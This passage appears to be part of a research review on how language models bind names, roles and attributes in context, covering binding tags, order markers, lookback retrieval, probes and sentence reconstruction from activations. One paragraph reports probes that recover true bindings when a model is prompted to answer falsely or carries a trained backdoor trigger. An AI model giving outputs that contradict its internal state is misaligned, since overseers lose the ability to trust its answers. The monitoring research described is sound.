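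The probes carried over to new people at the target person's own token, where the question is well defined, with 59.4 to 64.4 percent accuracy. These scores are better than they look because the models process text from left to right, so the activation at "doctor" is the same before "treated" and before "was treated". The probe can therefore only guess when the target comes first, which limits its accuracy on active and passive sentences to 75 percent. A random 16-dimensional slice of Qwen's activations reached 71.3 percent, so the probe on the full vector may have overfit the training pairs. The results suggest that different nouns share a role code to some extent, but three pairs of people are too few to show how general it is.

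An untrained network would be a useful comparison here too. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, made that comparison on a much smaller scale. They trained four models from scratch, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its word vectors. Each model read a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and a linear readout had to mark the words that answer it. With the trained layers frozen, the readout reached F1 scores of 36.4 to 44.7 percent, 12 to 19 points higher than with random layers. Training the whole model further on the task raised the scores to between 44.6 and 65.8 percent, so ordinary language modeling had made only part of the information easy for a linear readout to recover. The sentences were not built to be reversible, so plausibility may have helped.

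When Dawlah and colleagues asked Qwen questions like "Who treated someone?", it favored the right person 79 percent of the time, and the larger Gemma did so 99 percent of the time. A probe could read the role from Qwen's activations almost perfectly. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the models' role assignments by pushing the activations in chosen directions. They found no effect, but a check of their editing method failed on all three models, so this result is hard to interpret. A later section describes more specific edits by McCoy and colleagues, whose tasks include turning active sentences into passive ones.

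## Linking names to attributes in context

In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", Alice and Bob are both subjects, and Laos and Peru fill the same position in their sentences. A model that represented only these grammatical roles could not answer "Where does Bob live?", because it would also need the link between Bob and Peru. A model can learn from its training data that Lima is in Peru and store that fact in its weights, but it can get the link between this Bob and Peru only from the text it is reading, so the link has to be in its activations.

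### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks a name and its attribute with the same tag, called a binding ID. For example, "Alice" and "Laos" get one tag, and "Bob" and "Peru" get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

They write the activation at a name e in pair k as Γ_E(e, k), and the activation at an attribute a as Γ_A(a, k). The important part is what these functions leave out. The activation at "Laos" is Γ_A(Laos, 0), which depends on the word and the tag number but not on Alice. Feng and Steinhardt also proposed that each function is a sum:

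Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is a vector for the word and b is a vector for the tag. The code adds these vectors rather than multiplying them as a tensor product representation would. Addition is enough because each word has its own token, but it would not be enough if one activation had to hold both pairs.

The hypothesis makes two predictions that don't depend on the additive form. One is factorizability, meaning that one word's activation can replace another's without carrying over the name it was paired with. Suppose the model also reads "Carol lives in Cuba. Dan lives in Chad." Replacing the activation at "Laos" with the one at "Cuba" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Cuba, because both countries have tag 0. If the activation at "Cuba" instead recorded that Cuba goes with Carol, the model would find no country matching Alice.

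Feng and Steinhardt made such replacements at every layer of LLaMA 30B, holding the activations at the other words fixed. The model's answers followed the tags. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model answered Cuba when asked about Carol, but gave the countries roughly equal probability when asked about Alice.

The other prediction is position independence. If the model matches tags, it shouldn't matter where in the text the activations are. The models in this study encode each token's position separately from its content, so Feng and Steinhardt could move the activations at "Alice" and "Bob" past each other without changing the activations themselves. This hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries' activations had a small effect, which favored the later country regardless of which person it was paired with.

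### What happens when the tags trade places

The additive form allows a more direct test. In this toy version, the first two numbers stand for the word and the last one is the tag:

```
Alice   1  0   1        Laos   3  0   1
Bob     0  1   2        Peru   0  3   2
```

Adding 1 to the last number for Laos and subtracting 1 from the last number for Peru swaps the countries' tags. Alice's tag now matches Peru's, so the model should give the wrong country for both people. Swapping the names' tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the correct answers.

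In a real model the tags are not in a separate column, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between them. They averaged the activations of second countries over many texts and subtracted the average for first countries. With enough different countries, the word vectors cancel and the difference between the tags remains. They did the same for names. These are the percentages of answers that matched the original text:

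| Tags swapped | Predicted home for Alice | Correct for first person (%) | Correct for second person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Laos | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | Peru | 0 | 3 |
| Names | Peru | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Laos | 97 | 99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 percent or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. In the actual prompts, people lived in "the capital city of" a country and the model had to name the city, so swapping a tag changed an answer that the model could not copy from the text.

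This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags. It is also evidence of a shared rule, since one average difference works for many names and countries. Because the pairings were arbitrary, the model could not have stored a separate vector for each person's home during training. However, the test did not put familiar words into unfamiliar roles, since it still used names as names and countries as countries.

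Feng and Steinhardt constructed new tags by combining two tag differences in various proportions, and many of these worked, so the tags don't have to come from a fixed list. When the tags for the two pairs were too close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as if the model could no longer distinguish them.

Tags also transferred between tasks. In texts about three people and their countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences taken from other texts. Accuracy was 88 percent with the task's own differences, 87 with those from texts that list all the names before all the countries, 80 with those from texts about fruits, 71 with those from texts about colored shapes, and 47 with those from short biographies. Guessing would give 33 percent. Swapping tags worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. On one question-answering task,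 Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Tags as a record of order

Alice and Laos are the first name and the first country in these texts, so their tag might simply mean "first". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested this with lists of seven pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". The model had to complete a phrase like "Box Z contains the" at the end of each prompt.

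They collected the activations at the box's letter in that final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations lay along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned. The other models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Pythia families, showed a similar pattern.

If the model uses this direction, pushing an activation along it should move the answer down the list. Suppose "Carol lives in Cuba" follows the sentences about Alice and Bob. One step at "Alice" in the question should change her country from Laos to Peru, and two steps should change it to Cuba. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was "coffee", and one to six steps produced "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The edits repeated "map" and skipped "coat", which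 came between "map" and "string" in the list. Over many prompts, however, the number of steps roughly matched how far down the list the most strongly boosted item was.

Dai and colleagues separated token position from order by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which shifts every later token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This is compatible with position independence, because the model could assign the tags by order when it processes the text, and moving the activations afterwards would not change the tags they already contain.

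Dai and colleagues also tested sentences that don't put the item in the box, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The correlation between the items' and boxes' values fell only slightly, so the direction mainly encodes order, not whether an item is in a box. It can link names to attributes when a text lists both in the same order, but it would give the wrong pairing for a text that introduces Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru in that order and then puts Alice in Peru.

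Some evidence suggests that the direction reflects more than counting. When several items shared a box, matching item-box pairs still tended to be closer together along the direction than arbitrary pairs. But Dai and colleagues examined activations only in the question, not in the list, so their results don't show how the model assigns the order markers.

### Looking back for the answer

After the model identifies Bob as second, it still has to retrieve Peru. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in between, a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, here an order marker. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the content to be retrieved, which they call the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention compares the pointer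 with the addresses and retrieves the payload stored with the matching address.

Answering a question takes two lookbacks. For "Where does Bob live?", the binding lookback would use Bob's order marker to retrieve Peru's marker, "second country". The answer lookback would then use that marker to retrieve the word "Peru".

Copying one activation can show which stage the model has reached. Suppose the original text is the usual one, with a question about Bob, and the source text is "Bob lives in Cuba. Alice lives in Chad. Where does Bob live?" The correct answer is Peru for the original text and Cuba for the source text. If the source activation at the end of the question already contains the word "Cuba", copying it into the original run should change the answer to Cuba. If it contains only a pointer to the first country, the answer should change to Laos, the first country in the original text,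 which is wrong for both texts.

Prakash and colleagues found both effects in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what a character believes a container holds. Copying the final token's activation from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced the third answer, which neither text supports. Copying it from layers after 56 produced the source text's answer in all 80 test cases. The model thus seems to hold a pointer to the answer for many layers before it retrieves the word.

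Transferring the finished answer or damaging the activation would not easily explain an answer that is wrong for both texts. The experiment also shows when the model replaces the marker with the word, which the tag swaps did not. But the stories had only two characters, and the test included only cases the model had answered correctly.

### Longer lists

In a text about two people, each person is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of linked words and found that order markers work well only near the ends. They compared three ways a model might retrieve an answer:

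- **Positional:** return the country in the second sentence.
- **Lexical:** return the country that goes with the name "Alice".
- **Reflexive:** follow a pointer that leads directly to the word "Cuba".

All three give the same answer in normal use, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts on which they disagree. Here is their design applied to Alice and Bob:

```
Original                   Source

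Alice lives in Laos.       Bob lives in Laos.
Bob lives in Peru.         Alice lives in Cuba.
Carol lives in Cuba.       Carol lives in Peru.
Dan lives in Chad.         Dan lives in Chad.
Where does Dan live?       Where does Alice live?
```

They copied the final token's activation from the source run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. A positional signal should produce Peru, because the source question is about the second person. A lexical signal should produce Laos, Alice's country in the original run. A reflexive pointer should produce Cuba, the answer in the source run. If the copied activation had no effect, the answer would remain Chad.

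With 20 groups, the positional signal controlled almost all answers at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20 percent in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the positional signal indicated. The model seemed to encode the position only roughly, for example as somewhere around the tenth sentence. In tests with 3 to 20 groups, the signal became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. Linear probes also identified the middle positions less accurately.

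The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper, and which one mattered more depended on the question. For "Where does Alice live?", the answer, "Laos", comes after the name in the context. The activation at "Laos" can therefore contain information about "Alice", so the model can search for her name there. "Who lives in Laos?" is harder because the activation at "Alice" cannot contain information about a later word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the activation at "Laos" instead stores a pointer back to "Alice", which the model retrieves when it processes "Laos" in the question.

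A reflexive pointer to "Cuba" is easy to confuse with the word "Cuba" itself. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source answers that did not occur in the original text. Copying the activation before retrieval did not produce the missing word, as expected if the activation held a pointer, because the text did not contain the word it pointed to. Copying it one layer later did produce the word, so the model could still give answers from outside the text.

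They then modeled the score of each candidate i as a sum of the three signals:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate positions p, l and r, respectively. N is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For Gemma 2 2B, this formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that put all the probability on position p reached 0.44. Giving every candidate the same probability did slightly better, at 0.50, because it did not put all the probability on a single answer that was often slightly off.

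The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also explains why a shared tag could look like the whole mechanism in experiments with only two people. When Feng and Steinhardt moved Cuba's activation into Alice's text, a purely lexical search for "Alice" should have missed it, because Cuba had come from a text about Carol. The model still returned Cuba, so it relied mainly on order tags in that short text. The other signals become visible in long lists because order is unreliable there.

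With about 10,000 tokens of filler text in total, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Reading complete statements from activations

An ordinary probe can find "Laos" in an activation, but it doesn't show who lives there. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) combined word probes with a measure of whether two activations belong together. Their method should produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) from the example text.

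Separate linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token, and each can also output "none". For each country, occupation or food detected, the method then chooses the name with the highest binding score. At "Laos", for example, it compares the scores for Alice and Bob. It needs no probe trained specifically on the statement that Alice lives in Laos.

To build the binding score, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two pairs' tags by moving each tag to the midpoint. The model could then only guess between Laos and Peru. Next, they looked for changes that would restore the link. If x is a change at the names, y is a change at the attributes and F(x, y) is the average probability of a correct answer, they computed the matrix

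H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

This matrix shows which pairs of changes help when made together. Its strongest directions form a small subspace, and the binding score is a weighted dot product of two activations within it. Swapping the parts of two names' activations that lie in this subspace also swapped the names' attributes. Feng and colleagues computed the subspace from texts about two people, but it also worked for texts about three.

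The probes were trained on simple template sentences and tested on short stories and Spanish translations, using a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. They were scored with the Jaccard index, the number of correct statements found divided by the number of different statements in the true and predicted sets combined. For example, if Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in another country, but the method returns LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Laos), one of three different statements is correct and the score is 1/3. The probes came within 10 percent of the score from prompting the model for the information.

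Feng and colleagues also tested three cases in which the model's answers were unreliable. In the first, the prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly. In the second, the model had been trained to misbehave when it saw a trigger, which is called a backdoor. The third involved gender stereotypes about occupations. In all three, the probes' statements matched the text better than the model's answers did. A binding can thus remain recoverable when the model's output contradicts it.

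The method has a small, fixed vocabulary and doesn't detect the relation itself. It outputs "LivesIn" whenever it links a person to a country, because that is the only relation available for countries, so "Alice fled Laos" could become LivesIn(Alice, Laos). It also can't determine who hired whom in "Alice hired Bob", since both are names. Feng and colleagues list such roles, and facts that change, as future work.

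Recovering bindings that change during a text may require a different method. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B as it processed texts about moving objects among seven boxes. The final token's activation did not consistently encode the overall state of the boxes, though the information might still be spread over earlier tokens.

### A complete circuit in a two-layer model

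Large models have too many interacting parts for anyone to trace a binding from start to finish, so *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 study, trained a transformer with only two layers and no feed-forward networks. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of what appears to be the same project, gives more detail. Each prompt listed five to eight facts, each made of a name, a relation and a value, and ended with a question. The trained model answered every test question correctly.

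In the example, the first layer stores the fact about Alice at the comma that follows it. One attention head writes an address for "Alice" and "lives in", and the other writes the payload, "Laos". The second layer compares the question with the addresses and retrieves the payload from the best match.

The address could have been atomic, but it was almost exactly a sum:

address(Alice, lives in) ≈ average + Alice + lives in

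This formula explained 99.8 percent of the variation among 1,000 combinations. Since it reuses one vector per name and one per relation, it could not fit 1,000 unrelated vectors that well.

A sum is enough for the lookup. Suppose the vectors for the two names and two relations all have length 1 and are perpendicular, and ignore the average. The question "Where does Alice live?" then has these dot products with four possible addresses:

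| Address | Dot product |
|---|---|
| Alice + lives in | 2 |
| Alice + works in | 1 |
| Bob + lives in | 1 |
| Bob + works in | 0 |

The correct address scores highest because both parts match. In the trained model, the correct comma had the highest score in every test prompt, by an average margin of more than 100. When the researcher put the address requested by the question on a different fact, the model's prediction became uncertain. When the researcher also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's value. This lookup resembles the lexical mechanism in larger models because it searches by name rather than order.

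The study also tested whether sparse autoencoders could find these addresses. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, where each feature ideally stands for something recognizable. The features reproduced the activations almost perfectly. Individual features identified the payloads with an average F1 score of 0.958, but the best single feature for a full address averaged only 0.195. A linear probe identified the full addresses from the same activations with 100 percent accuracy.

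An additive code would be expected to produce part of this gap. If ten relations were equally common, a feature that detected Alice perfectly would be right only one time in ten as a detector of "Alice, lives in", for an F1 score of about 0.18. A separate feature for "lives in" could identify the relation. But the autoencoder did not recover the names and relations cleanly either, scoring 0.585 for names and 0.778 for relations even at the output of the head that writes the address.

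Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) had warned about this kind of problem in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They said a search for meaningful vectors could miss important features or combinations, which they call "dark matter", and that one concept might appear as several "echo" features, which could have different effects on the output.

Some of the missing information may be in how strong each feature is. *Order by Scale* describes a small transformer that records the order of two items by weighting them differently in a sum. The sums 2 × Laos + Peru and 2 × Peru + Laos contain the same two features, so a list of active features would not reveal the order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained autoencoders on this kind of model and found features whose strength tracks order. An analyst who checks only which features are active can therefore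 miss a binding that the autoencoder contains.

### When tags emerge

None of these studies explains why a network learns tags instead of memorizing pairs. To find out, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch. Each input had five tokens, as in "Alice Laos Bob Peru Bob", where the correct output is "Peru". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and their pairings changed from input to input.

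To test for tags, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final token separately for inputs that asked about the first pair and inputs that asked about the second. They subtracted one average from a new activation and added the other. If the network used a shared tag, this should make it answer "Laos" instead of "Peru". The flip rate is the percentage of inputs on which the answer switched this way. They estimated the averages from half the names and tested them on the other half, so success could not depend on the particular name.

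| Training condition | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Any token can be a name or an attribute | 100 |
| Every token has only one of these roles | 44 |
| Vocabulary of five tokens | 23 |
| Larger vocabularies | At or near 100 |

With a vocabulary of five tokens, there are at most 800 possible inputs, few enough for a network to memorize. A large vocabulary makes memorizing much harder and a method that works for any token more useful. In a related pattern-completion task, networks with small vocabularies first found a solution based on token statistics and developed a more abstract one only after much more training.

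The transformer architecture was not necessary, since a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the tokens at once, also reached a flip rate of 100 percent. Li and Webb conclude that diverse training data matters more than architecture, although they don't know how the perceptron implements its tags. Their networks were small and handled only two pairs at a time.

The 44 percent is harder to interpret. Li and Webb say that in their experiments on role bias they measured flip rates with the roles reversed, so that tokens the network had seen only as attributes served as names. If they did the same in the binding task, the networks may have had tags that worked for familiar names but did not fully extend to tokens in a new role. Measuring the same networks' flip rates with the usual roles would show whether the tags were missing or just limited to the roles seen in training.

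## Two bindings on one token

In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", no single activation has to hold both pairs. There is more reason for one activation to hold two pairs in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" is the object of both verbs and comes after both names. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether one activation can hold information about two people and whether the model uses all of it.

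### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. Each of their 10,000 prompts described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patient or brave. They collected the layer 45 activation at the period ending each of the 32 sentences.

An ordinary probe for "patient" could miss the trait if the code for Alice's patience changed once the text moved on to Bob. The multi-slot probe allows for such changes. It consists of four linear classifiers, called slots, which all eight characters share. Each character also has a router, a linear map that computes from the activation how much weight each slot should get. Given an activation from Bob's description, the probe works as follows:

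1. Each slot scores all 15 traits.
2. Alice's router assigns the slots four weights that sum to 1, for example 0.05, 0.9, 0.03 and 0.02.
3. The probe adds up the slots' scores using these weights, and the trait with the highest total is its prediction for Alice.
4. Bob's router assigns different weights to the same four sets of scores, which gives the prediction for Bob.

Training adjusted the slots and routers together to predict the trait of every character described so far. Nobody assigned the slots particular jobs, but two of them specialized. One predicted the trait of whichever character the text was describing, and the other predicted the trait of the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call them the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot:

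| Description the activation comes from | Slot for Alice | Slot for Bob | Slot for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | current | | |
| Bob | prior | current | |
| Carol | others | prior | current |

On held-out prompts, the probe was nearly perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one. It did much worse for characters further back, except the first in the list. Overall accuracy was 29.7 percent with one slot, 47.0 with two, 54.2 with three and 56.3 with four, while guessing would give about 7. These averages are low because most predictions concern characters further back. A probe that was always right about the current and previous characters and guessed the rest would score about 46 percent, close to the result with two slots. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount from one slot to two in Llama 3.3 70B.

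The result shows that the bindings can be extracted. Because the characters share the slots, it also shows that the code for "the previous character is brave" is similar enough across list positions for a single classifier to work at all of them.

The two slots use largely unrelated directions for the same trait. The correlation between their weights was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. A detector for "the current character is brave" would therefore mostly miss the same fact about the previous character.

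Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how the traits relate to one another within each slot. If "patient" and "calm" have similar weights in one slot, they might also have similar weights in the other. They measured the similarity of every pair of traits in each slot and correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was 0.34. It would be 1 if one slot were a rotated copy of the other, because rotating a set of vectors doesn't change their similarities.

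The correlation would be higher under the simplest tensor product code. If the model multiplied each trait vector by a role vector for "current" or "previous", the similarities between traits would be the same in both roles. But the low correlation doesn't rule out a tensor product code, because a further linear map could distort the two roles differently. Probe weights are also noisy estimates, and they may not match the vectors the model adds.

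### What the model does with the copy

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to lists of six characters with one-word traits. One question was "Who came after Alice?" They ran the model on an original text and on a source text in which Alice and Carol had traded places. These are the four sentences that matter:

```
Original              Source

Alice is tall.        Carol is funny.
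Bob is cool.          Bob is cool.
Carol is funny.       Alice is tall.
David is brave.       David is brave.
```

They copied only the activations at the sentences about Bob and David from the source run into the original run. Those sentences have the same words and positions in both texts, so the copied activations can differ from the ones they replaced only in the information they carry about earlier characters. In the source text, Alice comes right before David, and the copying shifted the model's answer from Bob toward David.

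Copying only the attention keys, which determine which tokens attention finds, had a larger effect than copying only the values, which determine what it retrieves. The model thus seems to search for a token that carries "the previous character was Alice".

Bogdan and Lindsey next asked the model whether any neighboring characters had opposite traits. Patching could also have copied a conflict that the model had already detected, so they instead steered the activation at "cool", subtracting the direction for "the previous character was tall" and adding the one for "the previous character was uncool". This made the answer "yes" more likely, and the opposite change made it less likely. Steering worked on the input to the feed-forward layers but not on the keys and values, so the feed-forward layers probably compare the two slots. The experiment shows that these layers respond to the added direction,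 but it is weaker evidence that the model detects real conflicts this way.

The other two tests required retrieving a fact about one character. In the first, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in the source text, but nobody was tall in the original. Copying the activations at Alice's sentence made "yes" more likely, while copying those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect. In the second, the model had to complete "The tall character is named", and the source text had Alice's and Carol's traits swapped. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the answer, but copying those at Bob's and David's did not.

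A probe can read Alice's trait from tokens about Bob, but the model uses the tokens about Alice to answer. This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that a model can use information for some purposes but not for others. However, the probe results come from the long descriptions, while the tests of use come from the short lists. Probing the short lists as well would close this gap.

Alice's own tokens remained available in these tests, so the model might still use the copy if it had no other source. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment that blocks attention from the answer position to a name's own tokens but not to the surrounding context. The model then produced mostly wrong names, or no name at all. Context tokens generally did not store the name in a form the model could retrieve, except when they gave a factually correct description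 of the entity. This is only indirect evidence about the prior-entity slot, because the context described the same entity, not the next one in a list.

### Sentences with a shared object

Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote texts meant to force two bindings onto one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a sentence like "Bob is the one who prepares", where the correct answer is "drinks". They wrote 100 such texts and tested all four combinations of person and verb for each. They counted only answers that named one of the two objects, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

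Two controls express the same facts without putting two bindings on the object:

| Version | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. | Many models often wrong |
| Separated | Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food. | Most models nearly perfect |
| Flipped | Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob. | Much better than shared object |

In the flipped version, both names come after "food", so the model can store "prepared food" at "Alice" and "consumed food" at "Bob".

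On the shared-object texts, Qwen3-32B, the smallest model tested, scored barely above chance. Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B also made regular errors. Stronger models did better within each family, with Claude Opus 4.5 beating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct.

A model can score up to 75 percent without having both bindings. Suppose it keeps only the pair closest to each object, "Bob consumes food" and "Alice consumes drinks". It then answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on the two about preparing, for an average of 75 percent.

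Even a perfect score would not show that the model stores both bindings. Each person prepares one item and consumes the other, so a model that stores only "Bob consumes food" could infer that Bob prepares the drinks.

Both companies have since released newer models, but there seem to be no published results for them on this test. Nobody can repeat the test in the same form on the newer Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject requests that supply the beginning of the answer, and in the newest ones thinking is always on. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model that reasons in writing often restates such a sentence as two separate ones. A correct answer would then not be evidence of what one token can hold.

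### Whether the limit is in storage

Bogdan and Lindsey attribute the errors to the difficulty of storing and retrieving two bindings on one token. A general limit on how many bindings a model can hold is an unlikely cause, since most models did well when the same facts came in separate sentences. Small models can also handle far more than four bindings on separate tokens. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can read before its recall falls halfway to chance. Qwen2.5-3B, which has less than a tenth of Qwen3-32B's parameters, reached the test's maximum of 24 pairs.

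The sentence type, which linguists call right-node raising, may be part of the difficulty. *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* gives the example "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA", and treats "NAFTA" as the object of both verbs. The first verb's object is delayed until the end of the sentence, which doesn't happen in either control. A sentence like "Alice prepares, on most days, food" would test the effect of the delay without adding a second binding.

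The shared-object sentence also doesn't strictly require two bindings on "food". The model could mark each person-verb pair and each object with the number of its sentence:

```
Alice prepares    1        food      1
Bob consumes      1
Bob prepares      2        drinks    2
Alice consumes    2
```

To complete "Bob is the one who prepares", a model using this method would look for "prepares" with "Bob" attached, find the number 2 and return "drinks". "Food" would need only one tag, even though two pairs share it. The open models' errors show that they don't reliably use this method or any other that works, but they don't show that "food" can't hold a second binding.

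The success of the frontier models is just as hard to interpret. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possible mechanisms. A model might compress each subject-verb pair into one vector and keep both vectors at "food". It might put each pair in its own slot there. Or it might store one pair at "food" and the other at the neighboring period.

The model might also combine the facts only when it reaches the question. In texts about changing states, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested competing descriptions such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." At a later mention of the cup, linear probes could recover both colors from one activation, and changing that activation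 in at most four dimensions controlled which color the model produced. But Steele and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the color from the earlier text when it needs it, so the later token seems to help select a binding rather than store it.

Errors that look like a storage limit can also arise when a model fails to use what it has stored. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied this with a memory test where a model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. The 15 open models wrongly reported a match in a median of 79 percent of cases where the same letter had appeared one or three places earlier, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches.

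A linear probe on the models' activations correctly classified a median of 95 percent of these errors, even though the models seemed to have lost the order. When Gong partly erased the identity of the competing letters in versions of the test with two to four places between the letters, performance improved in 42 of 43 comparisons. Sharpening the models' attention barely helped. The activations contained the position information, but the other letters interfered with the models' use of it.

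Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found a similar gap in a test of binding. Models read eight pairs of nouns and tasks, followed by 64 random tokens, and then had to give the task for one noun. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe still found the right task about 32 percent of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess among the eight tasks. In a version with six pairs, pushing the activation toward the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. So in some of the errors, the model failed to use a binding that was present. In about two thirds of the errors, the probe also missed the right task, and the binding may have been absent.

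The same method could show whether a model that fails the shared-object test didn't store a binding or didn't use it. If a probe recovered both pairs from "food" in an open model that answers wrongly, the model would have stored both bindings but failed to use one. Bogdan and Lindsey examined only the answers to these sentences, not the activations. The frontier models' success is harder to explain because researchers outside Anthropic and Google can't inspect the activations of Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

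## Rebuilding a sentence from the vector at its period

The period that ends a sentence comes after all of its words, so its activation could hold all of the sentence's bindings, many more than the two at "food". McCoy and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed the preceding text reasonably well from the activation at a punctuation mark, and others who found a sentence's truth or sentiment encoded there. These results suggest that punctuation activations summarize the text before them, and McCoy and colleagues wanted to know what form the summary takes.

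### Writing the text back out

They used three kinds of text:

| Text | Example | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Here is a list of words: lion, trouble, kindness. | 3 to 5 different nouns out of 300 |
| Simple sentences | The spy helped the poet. | 80 occupations, 16 verbs |
| Complex sentences | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | 80 nouns, 20 verbs, 10 adjectives |

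The complex sentences vary in grammar. Some are passive, some have relative clauses and some join two clauses.

McCoy and colleagues ran these texts through seven open models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, and collected the period's activation at five depths, from the first layer to the last. For each model, depth and kind of text, they trained a decoder, a six-layer transformer, to reproduce the text from this vector alone. They counted an output as correct only if every word was right and in the right place.

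The decoders rebuilt every simple sentence in the test, for all seven models at all five depths. They typically got more than 85 percent of the lists and more than 50 percent of the complex sentences exactly right. This scoring is strict because the complex example has seven content words, and a decoder that independently got each one right 95 percent of the time would rebuild only about 70 percent of such sentences.

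The simple sentences cover all 102,400 combinations of subject, verb and object, and McCoy and colleagues split them at random, with 81,920 for training and 10,240 for the test. Each noun is therefore about equally common as subject and object, so the decoder could not have determined who helped whom from the nouns alone. But the subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so a vector that recorded only the words and their order would also allow a perfect score.

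### Why exact recovery proves little

A sentence can in principle be recovered perfectly from nearly any vector that depends on all of it, so perfect recovery is not strong evidence of structure. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models almost surely map different prompts to different activations, even at the last token alone. This holds both at the start of training and afterwards.

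Transformers can give different texts different vectors even though, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, normalization, attention and other components can turn different vectors into the same output. A function can produce the same output for some inputs without doing so for the inputs that matter. Squaring, for example, turns both 2 and −2 into 4 but gives different results for 1, 2 and 3. Texts are separate points in a continuous space, so two of them would produce the same vector only by coincidence.

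The proof guarantees only that there is one correct answer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that computing it is the hard part. Nikolaou and colleagues give a procedure that recovers a prompt from the activations at all its tokens, but they leave efficient recovery from just the final vector to future work.

McCoy and colleagues' decoders succeeded on new sentences, where a lookup table of whole sentences would fail. The activations must therefore follow some regularity that the decoders could learn.

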